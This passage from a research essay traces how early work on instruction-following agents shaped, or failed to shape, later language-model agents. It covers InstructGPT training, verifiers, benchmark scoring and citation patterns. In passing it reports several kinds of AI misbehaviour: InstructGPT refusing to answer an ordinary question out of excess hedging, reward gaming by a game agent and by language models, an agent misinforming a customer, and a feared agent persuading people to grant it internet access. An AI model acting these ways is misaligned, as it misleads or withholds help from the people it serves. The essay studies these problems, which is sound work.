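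The penalty can't correct a mistake in what people reward. InstructGPT sometimes hedged far too much. When asked what would happen if you fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused the problem by telling labellers to reward humility.

The 2018 advice to keep updating the reward model also survived in a weaker form. Kenton and colleagues explained that continuous updates are hard to manage because developers have to balance how fast the reward model and the policy change. Recent projects had preferred to collect feedback in batches. Ouyang and colleagues did the same, though most of their comparisons came from models trained only by imitation.

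In these cases, a lesson survived if developers still needed it to train a model on single replies. This pattern is easy to see in hindsight, and it rests on one change in the field and a handful of lessons. But it explains why the same people kept some lessons and not others, which people's careers can't explain.

### What returned when models began to act

Kenton and colleagues warned that their distinction between language agents and agents that control machines could be fuzzy, since someone could connect a language agent's output to a machine. They also worried that a language agent might persuade a person to give it access to the internet. That same year, without any such persuasion, OpenAI developed WebGPT, which used a web browser to answer questions.

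In 2018, Leike and colleagues expected agents like today's language model agents. They wrote about ordering food, answering emails and engineering software, and pointed out that an agent with a web browser is less constrained than a single robot arm. The models that gave single replies in the years between were a departure from the agents they had in mind.

When models began to use tools, users could again see a correct result without seeing how the agent had reached it. Cao and colleagues wrote that moving from generating text to carrying out tasks exposed "a critical gap in evaluation methodology", because benchmarks mostly measured whether an agent finished a task, not how. Jain and colleagues had made much the same complaint about navigation in 2019, but the gap was new to people coming from chat models.

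Researchers also rediscovered some of the same solutions. The verifier that Froger and colleagues built for their phone assistant lets the agent look up anything and enforces an order only where one action depends on another, much as the BabyAI verifier enforced an order only where the instruction required one. Froger and colleagues don't cite BabyAI, and they didn't need it to reach this design, because anyone who checks a long task against a fixed sequence soon finds that the program rejects good work.

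One older remedy, penalising an agent for side effects that would make future tasks harder, depended on the agent having an environment. Kenton and colleagues noted that this requires a description of the possible future goals, which is simple in a gridworld but much less clear in a conversation. A software agent again has an environment, with files it can delete and accounts it can change, but listing every future task that might need those files is still much harder than listing the squares of a grid.

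### What pretraining made unnecessary

Much of the early research addressed a shortage of data. Bahdanau and colleagues needed more than 100,000 examples to get their best results on 990 instructions written in an artificial notation. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, which users could ask for almost anything, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings.

The comparison overstates how much less data InstructGPT needed. For each ranked prompt, a labeller ordered between four and nine replies, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The total is at least 198,000 pairs, more than the number of examples AGILE used. The main difference is in how much data each model needed per instruction. AGILE had over a hundred examples of every instruction, while most of InstructGPT's comparisons for a given prompt came from a single labeller.

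GPT-3 had already learned a great deal of language, so the extra training that produced InstructGPT mainly had to change how the model used it. For the main version of InstructGPT, this training took about 1.6% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. More than 96% of the extra training data was in English, yet when asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. Ouyang and colleagues chose such prompts as illustrations and didn't measure how often InstructGPT succeeded, but they noted that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

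Pretrained models can already interpret words like "red" and "above", so developers have little use for a paper about teaching an agent those words. If that paper also contains a useful remark about unclear instructions or faulty rewards, fewer people will see it. Lessons could plausibly have been lost this way, though this is hard to prove. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't give developers a way to check whether an agent had followed a procedure.

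### Benchmarks carry their scoring with them

Researchers who adopt a benchmark usually adopt its definition of success. Cao and colleagues list SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and τ-bench as benchmarks that prioritize reaching the correct end state. Fried, Bisk and Narasimhan, who were among the earlier researchers, helped create three of these, so a lack of contact between those researchers and agent developers doesn't fully explain the problem.

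Navigation researchers had not fully adopted measures of route fidelity either. Room-to-Room was still the field's most used benchmark three years after Jain and colleagues criticised it. It would have been surprising if people building tests for websites and customer service had adopted these measures. They also couldn't have copied them directly, because the distance between two paths through a building has no obvious equivalent in a conversation about a refund.

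Some agent benchmarks did check how an agent reached its result. Froger and colleagues describe ToolSandbox, which uses milestones and forbidden events to check an agent's progress as well as its result. Cao and colleagues cite others that check whether an agent called the right tools in a sensible order, but object that these tests still don't check whether the agent had permission or told the customer the truth.

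Ouyang and colleagues found a related problem in the data used to train language models. Other researchers had trained models on collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, chosen partly because a program could score them. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 78% and 79% of the time over versions of GPT-3 trained on two such collections. Tasks that a program can easily score may leave out most of what people ask for, as DeepMind's team also found that year with its scripted tests in the Playhouse.

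### What recent papers cite

Recent papers on language model agents contain few references to the early research. The table counts the references in four papers from 2025 and 2026. A cited work counts as early instruction-following research if it first appeared between 2016 and 2020 and concerns an agent that receives language instructions and acts in an environment.

| Paper | Subject | All references | Before 2016 | 2016–2020 | Early instruction-following research |
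|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Following procedures | 42 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Froger and colleagues | A benchmark and its verifier | 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2025 | Asking for clarification | 36 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026 | Asking for clarification | 34 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 149 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The only match is ALFWorld, which Bisk co-authored and which connects text-based games with a simulated physical environment. Froger and colleagues list it among earlier benchmarks, not as a source for their verifier.

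The rest of the table suggests that the count is low, at one in 149, because the papers mostly cite work from the previous few years. Only six references of any kind come from 2016 to 2020, and one of those six is about an instruction-following agent, so the lists can't show that the authors passed over this field in particular. The sample is also tiny and not random, and two of the papers share authors. A missing citation doesn't prove that someone hadn't read the work, and a paper may cite a survey that covers it.

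The older references come from fields that had already studied the same problems in people. Cao and colleagues cite a 1975 book on the psychology of fair procedures when discussing agents that demand more checks from some groups of users than from others. The 2025 clarification study cites a 2004 thesis on how people ask for clarification in conversation.

The references in *Alignment of Language Agents* are a better test because the early research was still new in 2021, so its age can't explain what the paper left out. Kenton and colleagues cited more than fifty works from 2016 to 2020, including the AI Safety Gridworlds, the Atari experiment, *Inverse Reward Design* and the 2018 agenda. They knew this safety research well, as Tom Everitt had co-written the agenda and Geoffrey Irving the Atari study. But they cited no instruction-following agent from those years, although several had come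 from DeepMind, where they worked. The paper's scope can explain the omission, because it was about systems that produce language and these agents only had to understand it.

### Would researchers have found these problems anyway?

Many of the problems are much older than instruction-following agents, although all of these explanations assume that later work inherited something from research on those agents. Kenton and colleagues begin with Steven Kerr's 1975 article about organisations, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. Leike and colleagues trace worries about alignment back to Isaac Asimov's stories in the 1940s and a 1960 paper by Norbert Wiener. Software testers have long known that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

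For reward gaming, this objection is largely right. In the best-known early example, a boat in a video game went in circles collecting points, and nobody had given it instructions in words. The other cases that Kenton and colleagues describe involve text summaries and negotiation. Researchers would have expected language models to exploit their rewards even if nobody had built the early instruction-following agents.

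Hindsight also makes the early papers look more prophetic than they were. Bahdanau and colleagues' remark about the meaning of "above" now reads like a warning about verifiers, but most of their paper is about how to train a network on block arrangements. Other researchers worked on side tasks that helped agents learn words, or on the order in which to present demonstrations. Someone who searches these papers for today's problems will find them and tend to skip everything else.

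The objection is less convincing for problems that exist only because there is an instruction, since the boat had no directions to ignore. Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust a success rate, but researchers had to work with agents that were supposed to follow directions to come up with the test of removing an agent's instruction to see whether it still succeeds. They also had to do so to learn that a benchmark hides ignored directions when every described route is also the shortest one. Even here, a later paper that makes a similar point may owe nothing to the earlier one. For example, Cao and colleagues could see from τ-bench alone that an agent had booked the right flight but told the customer the wrong time.
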